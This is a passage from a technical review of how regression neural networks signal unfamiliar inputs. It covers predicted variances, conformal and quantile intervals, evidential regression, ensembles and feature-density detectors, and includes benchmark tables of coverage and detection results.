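The clearest errors caught were in the Regression Transformer, an unusual model that generates numbers digit by digit. It once produced "00913" when the true value was 0.913, an error large enough for a range check to catch easily. *S1-Omni* (2026) ran the same kind of test on two models that output a continuous number and found no comparable instability, so the problem seems to come from generating digits.

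A prediction can also look too ordinary without any drift. Weather models trained with squared error forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which mutes extremes, as *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) explains. Suppose that on 100 days the best possible forecast is 36 degrees, and the actual temperatures range from 33 to 39. In a test limited to the days above 38, every forecast will be too low. *Beyond the record* (2026) makes this point about tests restricted to extreme events. Underestimating a heat record therefore doesn't show that a model cannot extrapolate, and a range check may miss the record even if the model is working as intended.

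Ziomek and colleagues tested growing predictions directly on real data. They trained networks to predict a measure of how far apart the atoms in two structures lie, using nine measurements of each protein. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and tested on larger ones. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean.

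| Model | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network without layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Network with layer normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The network without layer normalisation made more extreme predictions on the larger proteins, and a range check could have caught some of them. Layer normalisation made such predictions rarer and improved accuracy, but errors still tended to grow with the size of the protein. A change that makes a regression network safer to use can therefore remove the most visible sign that an input is unfamiliar. Rocha and colleagues consider a plausible constant prediction more dangerous in some respects than an extreme one, because it arouses less suspicion.

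## Does predicting a distribution instead of a number restore the signal?

In a single pass, a regression network can also predict the spread around its predicted price, the two ends of an interval, or a probability for each price band. Two houses with the same predicted price can then get different confidence scores, which removes the main obstacle to a confidence signal. But the network learns these extra outputs only from familiar inputs, and in tests the predicted ranges often widened too little on unfamiliar ones, or even narrowed.

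### A predicted mean and variance

The simplest extension adds one output, so that the network predicts both the mean $\mu(x)$ and the variance $\sigma^2(x)$ of a bell curve. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Teaching Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning through Use Cases*, gives the loss for one training example as

$$L = \frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

This is the loss for a bell curve of fixed width, except that the width now depends on the input. The first term penalises wide curves, and the second penalises narrow curves that miss the target. Nobody has to label the training examples with an uncertainty, because the errors themselves teach the network how wide to make the curve. For a group of houses with the same inputs, setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives

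$$\sigma^2 = \text{average of } (y - \mu)^2$$

Suppose three such houses sold for 392,000, 402,000 and 442,000 dollars. The best mean to predict is 412,000 dollars, and the best standard deviation is about 22,000. The model therefore learns to predict a variance that matches the scatter of training prices around its predicted mean. That scatter is mostly aleatoric uncertainty, plus any error the model makes on the training houses.

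The training data contains no converted lighthouses, so the loss does not directly penalize a wrong variance for one. The network computes that variance from the same features as the price, so both are extrapolations.

In an exercise from Valdenegro-Toro's paper, a network that learned the noise perfectly could still predict less uncertainty for an unfamiliar input than for any familiar one. The task is to predict $\sin(x)$ from noisy examples with $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The standard deviation of the noise is $0.15/(1+e^{-x})$, which grows from about 0.006 at the left end to 0.144 at the right. A network that continued this pattern correctly would predict a standard deviation of about 0.0003 at $-2\pi$, far from any training example, even though its predicted mean there could be completely wrong. The exercise therefore uses an ensemble of five networks and measures epistemic uncertainty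 by the disagreement between their means.

There is also reason to expect the variance to rise. If the outputs drift towards the best constants, as Kang and colleagues found, the predicted variance approaches the variance of all the training targets. If four houses sold for 200,000, 300,000, 400,000 and 900,000 dollars, the overall standard deviation is about 269,000, much more than a good model would predict for an ordinary house. For the lighthouse, drift would therefore produce an unremarkable predicted price but a large predicted variance.

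However, not every network drifts this way. In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) compared methods on a simple curve-fitting problem and found that predicted noise varied much more outside the training range than inside it. They told reviewers they did not expect consistent results where there were no training data.

### Quantile and conformal intervals

Quantile regression predicts the ends of an interval directly. For a 90% interval, one output estimates the price that 5% of similar houses fall below, and the other estimates the price that 95% fall below. The network learns each quantile $q$ by minimising the pinball loss, which for a quantile level $\tau$ is

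$$\ell_\tau(y, q) = \max\big(\tau (y - q),\; (\tau - 1)(y - q)\big)$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, each thousand dollars by which the actual price exceeds $q$ adds 0.95 to the loss, while each thousand dollars by which it falls below $q$ adds 0.05. The loss is lowest when 5% of prices exceed $q$. The length of the interval could serve as an OOD score, but for unfamiliar houses it is an extrapolation, as a predicted variance is.

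Conformal prediction adds a mathematical guarantee and works with a plain regression model. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, describe the standard version. The user runs the trained model on held-out houses and records the size of each error. The interval for a new house is then

$$f(x) \pm Q$$

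where $Q$ is an error size that about 90% of the held-out errors do not exceed. Suppose there are 999 held-out houses and the 900th smallest error is 45,000 dollars. A house predicted at 412,000 dollars then gets an interval from 367,000 to 457,000.

If the new house comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the 1,000. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 900, in which case the interval contains the true price. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, because larger errors produce wider intervals.

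The argument requires the held-out and new houses to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any outcome. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but a shift in the distribution usually breaks it. If the errors follow a bell curve and become three times as large on unfamiliar houses, the same intervals contain only about 42% of the true prices. A user who knew how the mix of houses had changed could reweight the held-out errors to match, but reweighting can't help with a lighthouse if the held-out data contain nothing like it.

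Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across houses. If 5% of houses are unusual, a 90% interval could contain the true price for 94% of ordinary houses but only 14% of unusual ones.

The length of this basic interval is $2Q$ for every input, so as an OOD score it has an AUROC of 50%, no better than chance. A combined method starts from quantile regression and extends both ends of every interval by the same amount, chosen on held-out data. This corrects coverage on familiar inputs, but it can't improve detection, because adding a constant to every length doesn't change how the inputs are ranked.

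*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) concludes that conformal prediction captures aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. That is slightly too strong, because the held-out errors also include the model's mistakes on familiar inputs, but they contain no information about its mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

### Coverage before and after a shift

Gustafsson and colleagues tested these methods on eight sets of small images, where each image has one number to predict. Two sets are synthetic and six are real, four of them medical. Two extra versions of each synthetic set bring the total to 12 tests. All the models used the same type of image network, and the researchers adjusted every method's intervals to contain exactly 90% of the targets on held-out familiar images.

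The table shows the percentage of test targets that fell within the intervals. The Gaussian method uses a network that predicts a mean and a variance. The Gaussian ensemble combines five such networks and adds the disagreement between their means to the variance.

| Prediction task | Training images, then test images | Conformal | Quantile | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
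| Number of cells (synthetic) | No shift | 91.2 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| Number of cells | 51 to 150 cells, then 1 to 200 | 55.4 | 52.2 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| Number of cells | None from 50 to 150, then 1 to 200 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 66.0 | 70.7 |
| Angle of a chair (synthetic) | No shift | 90.5 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 91.0 |
| Angle of a chair | 15° to 75°, then 0° to 90° | 61.6 | 66.1 | 62.3 | 61.7 |
| Angle of a chair | None from 30° to 60°, then 0° to 90° | 66.0 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
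| Wealth of an area, from satellite images | Different African countries | 87.1 | 82.4 | 84.5 | 86.6 |
| Volume of the heart's left ventricle | After contraction, then before it | 60.3 | 71.1 | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Size of a brain tumour | Different scans, split at random | 88.6 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 86.8 |
| Size of a skin lesion | Austria, then Australia | 70.8 | 72.0 | 79.7 | 82.3 |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Different hospitals | 84.1 | 68.4 | 58.9 | 54.9 |
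| Area of buildings, from the air | Two American cities, then rural Austria | 63.8 | 76.3 | 69.9 | 81.2 |

Without a shift, coverage was close to 90% for every method. With one, no method reached 90% on any of the real datasets. Coverage fell least for brain tumours, where a random split of the scans made the shift slight. When Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of test targets in steps, coverage fell progressively. Results were much the same for intervals designed for 80% and 95% coverage.

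The conformal and quantile results are especially concerning because both methods came with the coverage guarantee. Gustafsson and colleagues say that such guarantees can give "a false sense of security" if nobody checks whether the exchangeability assumption holds.

An uncertainty estimate can have low coverage and still be good at detecting unfamiliar images. If intervals doubled in length on those images while the errors grew fivefold, coverage would collapse, but the longer intervals would still clearly signal that the images were unfamiliar. Gustafsson and colleagues tested detection more directly in a second experiment. They rejected images when the Gaussian model's predicted variance exceeded a threshold, which they set to accept 95% of held-out familiar images. They also tried two scores based on the final-layer features: the distance to the ten nearest training images (kNN) and the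 density under a Gaussian mixture fitted to the training features (GMM).

Each cell below gives the coverage among accepted images and then the share of images accepted, both in per cent.

| Test | No rejection | Variance | kNN | GMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, wider range | 54.4 / 100 | 68.7 / 69.1 | 85.9 / 56.7 | 89.0 / 53.7 |
| Cells, missing middle | 66.0 / 100 | 65.3 / 97.5 | 87.4 / 53.6 | 89.1 / 49.4 |
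| Chairs, wider range | 62.3 / 100 | 64.8 / 92.4 | 86.0 / 70.3 | 90.2 / 65.5 |
| Chairs, missing middle | 69.4 / 100 | 69.0 / 98.1 | 91.2 / 67.4 | 91.2 / 64.9 |
| Wealth | 84.5 / 100 | 84.7 / 92.7 | 85.2 / 93.4 | 85.1 / 93.8 |
| Heart volume | 73.1 / 100 | 74.8 / 69.2 | 73.5 / 91.2 | 75.2 / 70.8 |
| Brain tumours | 87.4 / 100 | 87.9 / 97.9 | 89.1 / 94.7 | 88.4 / 97.4 |
| Skin lesions | 79.7 / 100 | 80.0 / 77.9 | 81.3 / 92.7 | 82.2 / 85.0 |
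| Cell nuclei | 58.9 / 100 | 58.9 / 99.9 | 60.9 / 84.6 | 59.6 / 90.6 |
| Buildings | 69.9 / 100 | 72.6 / 70.8 | 65.2 / 84.0 | 76.5 / 65.2 |

In the last six tests, all the test images come from the shifted source, so the acceptance rate is in effect an FPR95. With a score unaffected by the shift, it would be about 95%. With the predicted variance as the score, the rate was lower than that for heart volumes, buildings and skin lesions, but still more than two thirds. For cell nuclei it was 99.9%, so the predicted variances must have been lower on tissue from the new hospital than on familiar tissue. Yet the model's intervals contained only 59% of the targets for the new hospital's tissue.

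The variance also failed to flag most images with cell counts in the gap in the middle of the training range. About half of the test images had counts in that gap, so an overall acceptance rate of 97.5% means the threshold accepted at least 95% of them. Perhaps the network interpolated the variance between the counts on either side of the gap, as it would interpolate a prediction. The variance did flag many images with cell counts outside the training range, but few images of chairs at angles outside the training range.

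The GMM score worked almost perfectly on the synthetic sets but helped much less on the real ones. With the wider range of cell counts, the intervals contained about 14% of the targets for rejected images and 89% for accepted ones. For heart volumes, the figures were about 68% and 75%, so the score rejected many images on which the intervals were no worse than usual. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the difference but suggest that real images may need a better model of the training distribution. Changing the number of Gaussians in the mixture or the number of neighbours had no consistent effect.

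### Evidential regression

Evidential regression tries to predict epistemic uncertainty directly. Amini and colleagues start from the bell curve but treat its mean and variance as unknown. Their network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a distribution over possible bell curves. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the two uncertainties, expressed as variances, are

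$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

$\nu$ acts as a count of imaginary observations that support the predicted mean. Suppose the model outputs $\gamma = 412$, $\nu = 4$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 800$ for a family house, with prices in thousands of dollars. The aleatoric standard deviation is then 20 and the epistemic standard deviation is 10. If the lighthouse got the same outputs but with $\nu = 0.04$, its epistemic standard deviation would be 100.

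The loss has two parts:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid \gamma, \nu, \alpha, \beta) + \lambda \, |y - \gamma| \, (2\nu + \alpha)$$

The first part rewards a good fit, averaged over the possible bell curves. The second penalises a network for assigning a lot of evidence to a wrong prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both parts use only training examples, so neither requires a small $\nu$ for a lighthouse. Amini and colleagues acknowledged to reviewers that the method gives "no guarantees" of high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, but argued that their experiments supported it.

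The main experiment in "Deep Evidential Regression" trained a depth-estimation network on more than 27,000 indoor images and tested it on outdoor driving scenes. Uncertainty was clearly higher on the outdoor images. The separation was about as good as with ensembles or dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off, but evidential regression needed only one pass. The uncertainty also depended on $\lambda$. On a simple curve-fitting problem, uncertainty outside the training range shrank to zero as $\lambda$ decreased. A user with no unfamiliar data to test on would therefore have trouble choosing $\lambda$, as with ODIN's settings.

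Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found a more basic flaw. The fit to the data depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through the combination $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, so very different pairs of values fit equally well. With $\alpha = 3$, for example:

| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$ | Aleatoric standard deviation | Epistemic standard deviation |
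|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 38.5 | 1,000 | 4.4 | 21.9 |

Both rows fit any set of sale prices equally well. The penalty doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because it favours a smaller $\nu$ whatever the data are. A network that completely minimised the loss would push $\nu$ towards zero everywhere.

Meinert and colleagues attribute the good results to how training proceeds. The penalty pushes $\nu$ down faster where errors are larger, so $\nu$ ends up smallest where the network was slow to learn. They repeated the curve-fitting experiment with 50 networks and again found high epistemic uncertainty outside the training range. But the predicted aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, while the true value was 3 everywhere. They conclude that the epistemic output measures the speed of learning, and that only relative differences in it are meaningful.

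Meinert and colleagues also retrained the depth network with the ordinary loss for a mean and a variance. After 26,000 training steps, its standard deviations were well calibrated. After 45,000 steps, they were less well calibrated but separated indoor from outdoor images better. The evidential network's extra outputs may therefore explain little of its success. This is the most favourable result here for a plain predicted variance, though it comes from one pair of datasets that differ a lot. Meinert and colleagues can only speculate about the cause. They offer no fundamental fix for evidential regression and recommend using it as a heuristic.

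Later theory broadly supports them. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to classification and counts, and also describe the resulting uncertainties as relative rather than absolute. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue that evidential methods are better understood as energy-based OOD detectors, which can work despite measuring uncertainty poorly. The method may still be useful for detection, since AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked, but the loss doesn't ensure a correct ranking.

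*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) addresses a different problem. The gradients of the original loss vanish when predicted uncertainty is very high, so the network stops learning from those examples. The paper adds a term to keep it learning from them.

More recent papers are similarly cautious about the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which predicts how people click on search results, accepts the theoretical criticism and uses evidential learning as a heuristic. It relies on an extra penalty and early stopping to keep the predicted uncertainty from collapsing. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review whose discussion of evidential methods mainly concerns classifiers, lists overconfidence on inputs far from the training data among their known weaknesses.

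### Bins and a softmax

A designer can also turn a regression problem into a classification problem by dividing the price range into bins. The network then computes one logit per bin and applies a softmax. The predicted price is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities. Every classifier score, including the MSP, can then be computed for a house.

However, the MSP now depends on the bin width. Suppose the network's probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20,000. The table shows three measures of its confidence at different bin widths, given in thousands of dollars.

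| Measure | Bins of 10, curve centred in a bin | Bins of 40, curve centred in a bin | Bins of 40, curve centred on an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Entropy | 2.12 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Standard deviation | 20.2 | 22.8 | 23.4 |

The same predicted curve can therefore give an MSP of 0.20 or 0.68, depending on the bins. If all the bins are narrow and equally wide, this doesn't affect detection, because changing their width multiplies every MSP by about the same factor. With wide bins, the MSP also depends on where the curve sits relative to the bin edges. A prediction with a standard deviation of 30 thousand dollars is less certain than the one in the last column, but if its curve is centred in a bin, its MSP is 0.50 and that house would rank as more familiar.

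Entropy and standard deviation barely change with the position of the curve, so they are safer choices than the MSP. But entropy ignores the order of the bins, so it is the same whether a network splits its probability equally between two neighbouring bins or between one for cheap houses and one for expensive houses. The standard deviation distinguishes the two cases, but it would also flag familiar mansions if their prices vary more than those of ordinary houses.

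Any measure the user picks helps only if the probabilities spread out on unfamiliar houses. Weak features should spread them out, as in any classifier. Drift towards the best constant prediction should do the same. Here that constant is the share of training houses in each bin, which is usually a much wider distribution than the one predicted for a single familiar house.

The order of the bins could work against this. A blend of cat and dog features gives a classifier low confidence, but a blend of features from a cheap house and an expensive one may resemble a mid-priced house, for which the network has learned to make confident predictions. The benchmark of Gustafsson and colleagues includes neither binned nor evidential regression, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

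Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU classifiers become nearly certain when inputs are large enough, and the same is true of binned models. The predicted price is also an average of bin centres, so it always stays within the range they cover. A check for predictions outside that range would never flag anything, even for a house whose price belongs far above the top bin.

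## What does detect unfamiliar inputs to a regression model, and how well?

Predicted variances don't always reveal unfamiliar inputs, so other methods use the disagreement among several models or the activations inside one. These methods work well when researchers make inputs unfamiliar by adding noise. On groups of real materials, however, 15 detectors that use a regression network's features did barely better than chance.

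### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a set of models that learn the same task separately. Each starts from different random weights and may also train on a different random resample of the data. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the models' predictions, and their standard deviation serves as the OOD score. Suppose five house-price models give these predictions, in thousands of dollars:

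| Building | Five predictions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family house | 405, 410, 412, 415, 418 | 412 | 4.4 |
| Converted lighthouse | 250, 330, 410, 480, 590 | 412 | 117.7 |

The averages are identical, but the models disagree 27 times as much about the lighthouse.

They disagree because the training data don't fully determine how each input affects the output. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, illustrate this with a classifier with one input that hardly varies during training. The same can happen in a regression model that predicts house prices. Suppose every house in the training data has two bathrooms. One model might learn a base price of 300,000 dollars plus 50,000 per bathroom, and another might learn 400,000 dollars regardless of bathrooms. Both fit the training data equally well, but for a house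 with five bathrooms, the first predicts 550,000 dollars and the second predicts 400,000.

The models can also predict a variance each. For $M$ models with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, give the combined variance as

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[(\mu - \mu_i)^2 + \sigma_i^2\Big]$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the means. The first term measures disagreement, and the second is mostly noise in the prices. For detection, the first term is better on its own. Suppose old farmhouses are common in the training data but sell for erratic prices, so the models predict a standard deviation of 120 while disagreeing by only 4.4. Their combined standard deviation is 120.1. If the models predict a standard deviation of 20 for the lighthouse, its combined figure is 119.4, and the familiar farmhouse ranks as slightly more unfamiliar.

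Five models take five times as much computation to train and run as one. Dropout needs only one trained network, but still several passes through it. Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* that many modern networks contain no dropout layers.

An ensemble also works only if its models make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Straight-line extrapolation helps with this. Suppose three models agree on the price of a 300-square-metre house, the largest in the training data, and then add 1,800, 2,000 and 2,200 dollars per extra square metre. Their disagreement grows by about 163 dollars per square metre, so it exceeds the 4,400 dollars for the family house at about 327 square metres. In the earlier example with a slope of 2,000 dollars, a range check flagged only houses above 450 square metres. But if all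 the models' predictions move towards the average training price, as the results of Kang and colleagues suggest they might, the models could make the same wrong prediction.

Different weights do not guarantee different predictions. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections, for example, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. *Out-of-distribution detection for regression tasks*, the 2020 paper that measured entropy from many predictions, found evidence that varied weights may fail to produce varied predictions. Its method therefore rewards variety in the predictions themselves. It uses a distribution of unfamiliar inputs, chosen in advance, and estimates how varied the models are on those inputs from each model's distance to its nearest neighbour. Two models count as close if they make similar predictions, however different their weights are. A second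 network then learns to generate models that fit the training data but stay far apart by this measure. The result depends on the chosen distribution, since models that make different predictions on those inputs could still make similar predictions on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

Ensembles are not reliably better than single networks on real shifts either. In the benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues, an ensemble of five networks had better coverage on four of the six real datasets and worse on the other two.

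### Distance and density in the features

A single network also contains more information than its prediction. Its last layer adds up many features to get one number, and very different features can produce the same total. Suppose a model computes the price, in thousands of dollars, as

$$300 + 40h_1 + 20h_2$$

A family house with features (2.5, 0.6) and a lighthouse with features (0.3, 5.0) both get a predicted price of 412.

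A nearest-neighbour detector stores the feature vectors of the training houses and measures how far a new house is from the closest ones. If the nearest training house to the family house has features (2.4, 0.7), the distance is 0.14. If the nearest one to the lighthouse has features (1.0, 1.5), the distance is 3.57. In practice, the detector usually averages the distances to several neighbours.

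A density detector instead fits a distribution to the training features and flags inputs where the density is low. In a Gaussian mixture, this distribution is a sum of bell-shaped clouds. The squared distance of a feature vector $h$ from a cloud with centre $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ is

$$d^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the features vary in each direction. If their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step of 0.5 is half a standard deviation in the first direction but five in the second. A normalising flow is more flexible. It learns a reversible transformation that turns the features into a simple bell curve, from which it can calculate an exact density.

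These detectors need one ordinary pass through the network and no retraining. The nearest-neighbour version has to store the training features, which take up about 100 megabytes for 100,000 houses with 256 features each. A Gaussian mixture takes less space, but someone has to choose the number of Gaussians.

The features of unfamiliar inputs must also differ from those of familiar ones, and training a regression model does little to ensure this. Squared error depends only on whether one weighted sum of the features is right. In the extreme case, the features would vary along a single direction, and their density would add no information to the predicted price. Real networks keep more information than that, but not necessarily the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. The Gaussian mixture that Gustafsson and colleagues tested worked almost perfectly on synthetic images and much less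 well on real ones.

Slavutsky and Blei raise a different objection, that distance from the training data doesn't show whether a prediction will be wrong. They imagine a classifier with one input and test it over the input's whole range. If its training examples all lie near the decision boundary, it still does well far away, where the answer is obvious. If they all lie at the extremes, it does badly in the middle, because it never learned where the boundary is. Both tests contain inputs far from the training data, but only the second causes errors. To learn which shifts matter, their method takes small random samples of the training data and treats each as a different environment.

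### Output layers that depend on distance

Some networks build the distance into their predicted variance. One way is to use a Gaussian process as the last layer, which bases each prediction on how similar the input is to the training examples. With one noise-free training example and a standard measure of similarity, the variance at distance $d$ from it is

$$1 - e^{-d^2}$$

This variance is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. Its maximum is 1, the variance the designer assumed before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary predicted variance, it has to rise as the input moves away from the training examples.

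The distances the layer receives must also be meaningful. The meta-review of NeurIPS's *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) describes a method with two parts: a Gaussian-process layer that uses distances between features, and spectral normalisation, which ties those distances more closely to distances between inputs. Spectral normalisation limits how far a layer can stretch its input. Suppose each layer adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$, and the correction can stretch distances by at most a factor $c$ below 1. The distance between two inputs then changes by a limited amount:

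$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-x'\|$$

With $c = 0.5$, two inputs that start 10 apart remain at least 5 apart after one layer. After ten layers, they are only guaranteed to be about 0.01 apart, so the guarantee is weak in a deep network unless $c$ is small. The method also requires changing the network before training. The reviewers disagreed about the paper. The meta-reviewer shared the concerns of the reviewer who wanted to reject it, but thought the debate might make the paper worth publishing.

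Bui and Liu use a density instead of a Gaussian process. They first train a network to predict a mean and a variance in the usual way. Then they freeze the layers that produce the features and fit a normalising flow to the training features. The final variance divides the ordinary variance $\sigma_o^2(x)$ by the density $p(z)$ of the features $z$:

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{\sigma_o^2(x)}{p(z)}$$

The density cancels out of the formula for the mean, so for a given set of weights it changes only the uncertainty. If the ordinary standard deviation is 20 for both buildings, a density of 1 for the family house leaves it at 20, while a density of 0.01 for the lighthouse raises it to 200.

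Bui and Liu prove that their method is distance-aware, meaning that uncertainty increases with the average distance from the training features. They report results competitive with other recent methods under distribution shift, using a smaller model and a single pass. But the guarantee covers only distances between features, so it doesn't help when an unfamiliar input has familiar features. A low ordinary variance can also offset a low density. If the ordinary standard deviation fell to 5 for an unfamiliar house with a density of 0.1, the final standard deviation would be 15.8, less than the family house's 20.

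### Neuron activation coverage

Neuron activation coverage checks whether individual neurons are in states that are common on familiar data. The original version, for classifiers, measures how far the softmax output is from uniform. Franke and colleagues adapt it to regression by measuring how far the prediction is from the average prediction on familiar inputs.

This distance is not the OOD score. The method uses it to work out how strongly each neuron affects the output. With one output $f(x)$, an average prediction $\bar{y}$ and a standard deviation $s$, the distance is $L = |f(x) - \bar{y}|/s$. The state of a neuron with activation $z$ is

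$$\hat{z} = \text{sigmoid}\left(z \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\pm \frac{z}{s} \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)$$

The sign is positive if the prediction is above average and negative if below. The state therefore depends on how active the neuron is and how much it influences the prediction. Two houses with the same predicted price can have different states.

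Next, the method runs familiar inputs through the network and builds a histogram of the states of each neuron. For a new input, it looks up how common each neuron's state was. If $\kappa(\hat{z})$ is the height of the histogram at that state, the neuron's coverage is

$$\frac{\min(\kappa(\hat{z}),\, r)}{r}$$

where $r$ is a cap that keeps very common states from counting more than fairly common ones. With a cap of 2, a state where the histogram has a height of 3 scores 1, and a state with a height of 0.1 scores 0.05. The method averages these scores within each layer, adds up the layers, and takes the inverse as the uncertainty.

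The method requires one forward and one backward pass through an existing network, plus a histogram for every neuron. Because each neuron has its own histogram, the method can miss unusual combinations. If two neurons are always both high or both low on familiar houses, an input that makes one high and the other low may still get full coverage from each. A density fitted to both neurons together could detect such an input.

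### Tests with added noise

Franke and colleagues tested activation coverage on ten standard regression datasets, including wine, concrete and real estate. They made unfamiliar inputs by adding noise that moved every input feature by about four standard deviations. They measured how strongly each uncertainty score correlated with a label marking the altered inputs. Activation coverage had the highest correlation on six of the ten datasets, ahead of dropout and an ensemble of ten networks.

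This test is easy because, if a feature follows a bell curve, a shift of four standard deviations lets that feature alone separate familiar from altered inputs with an AUROC of about 99%. A detector could therefore do very well without using the network at all. Franke and colleagues also tuned the method's settings on inputs they had altered in the same way, as Liang and colleagues did for ODIN.

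In a second experiment, which used only familiar inputs, Franke and colleagues checked whether the scores tracked the size of the prediction errors. Activation coverage had the lowest correlation of the three methods on seven of the ten datasets. They count this as a strength, because it suggests that the score responds to unfamiliar inputs rather than to ordinary errors. A user who wants to know which predictions to trust would need another score to detect errors on familiar inputs.

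Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, also report good results with added noise. Their network predicts a target in two parts, a magnitude $\hat{R}$ and a direction $\hat{d}$. A correct direction is a vector of length 1, so any departure from that length suggests a problem. The uncertainty score is

$$u(x) = \hat{R}(x)\,\big|\,\|\hat{d}(x)\| - 1\,\big|$$

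A single number has no direction, so the method duplicates it to form a vector. A price of 412 becomes (412, 412), which has a magnitude of 583 and a direction of (0.707, 0.707). If the network predicts the right magnitude but a direction of (0.6, 0.6), which has a length of 0.849, the score is about 88.

The method suits outputs with several numbers better than single numbers such as prices. Every positive number has the same direction, (0.707, 0.707), so a network could learn that constant and give every house a score of zero. If it then predicted 412,000 dollars for a lighthouse that sold for 1.2 million, the score would still be zero because the error would be entirely in the magnitude. Choi and colleagues prove that the error is at least about as large as the score when the magnitude is nearly right, but this doesn't rule out large errors when the score is low. If targets can be positive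 or negative, the two opposite directions average to a shorter vector, so the score can reflect uncertainty about the sign. In a curve-fitting test with targets of both signs, uncertainty rose outside the training range.

Their main public regression test used depth estimation on indoor photographs. They added a random amount of noise to each test image and measured how well uncertainty correlated with error. The correlation was 0.49 for their method, 0.24 for an ensemble, 0.19 for dropout and 0.11 for evidential regression. Their method's predictions were less accurate than the ensemble's, with a typical error about 20% larger. On data from semiconductor manufacturing, without added noise, the correlation was 0.84 for their method and 0.32 for the ensemble.

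These correlations do not measure OOD detection. In the depth test, noisier images presumably led to larger errors, so a score that only measured the amount of noise would also correlate with error. The method's detection AUROCs come from a CIFAR-10 classifier, where it scored 82.2% on near sets and 86.5% on far ones, below the MSP's 86.7% and 89.0%. Training on blends of images raised these figures to 87.9% and 90.1%.

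Noise is probably easier to detect than most real shifts for methods that use inputs or features, since it can change every value at once. A real shift may change only details that the network has learned to ignore. Some scores still have trouble with noise, as the MSP's failures showed.

### Fifteen detectors on real materials

Yu and colleagues tested whether detectors designed for image classifiers also work on regression networks. They used graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as a set of atoms linked to their neighbours, to predict five properties of materials. They divided the materials by a simple rule, such as whether a material contains oxygen or has cubic crystals, and treated the larger group as familiar and the smaller as unfamiliar. They then trained the networks on 90% of the familiar materials and tested the detectors on equal numbers from the remaining 10% and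 the unfamiliar group.

Five properties, four network designs and 15 rules give 300 combinations. The researchers dropped those with fewer than 50 unfamiliar materials, which left 264, and trained each network with three random seeds.

All 15 detectors used final-layer features. Six measured distances or lengths, and five estimated densities. Two used random divisions of the feature space to isolate each material from the rest. One learned a boundary around the training data, and one used the part of ViM that doesn't need logits.

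The best detector compared the direction of each feature vector with that of the most similar training example. Its mean AUROC was 53.1%, and the other 14 ranged from 49.6% to 52.6%. Its FPR95 averaged 92.7%, compared with 95% for random scores. Such detectors commonly have AUROCs above 85% on image classifiers.

Yu and colleagues also trained two supervised probes to find out whether the features contained any usable signal. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from examples labelled familiar or unfamiliar, and a real detector doesn't have those labels. The mean AUROC was 54.3% for a linear probe and 54.2% for a small neural network, but results varied widely between tasks. The table shows averages across the four network designs. AUROCs are in per cent, and the last column shows how much larger the average error was on unfamiliar materials.

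| Predicted property | Average of 15 detectors | Best detector | Linear probe | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
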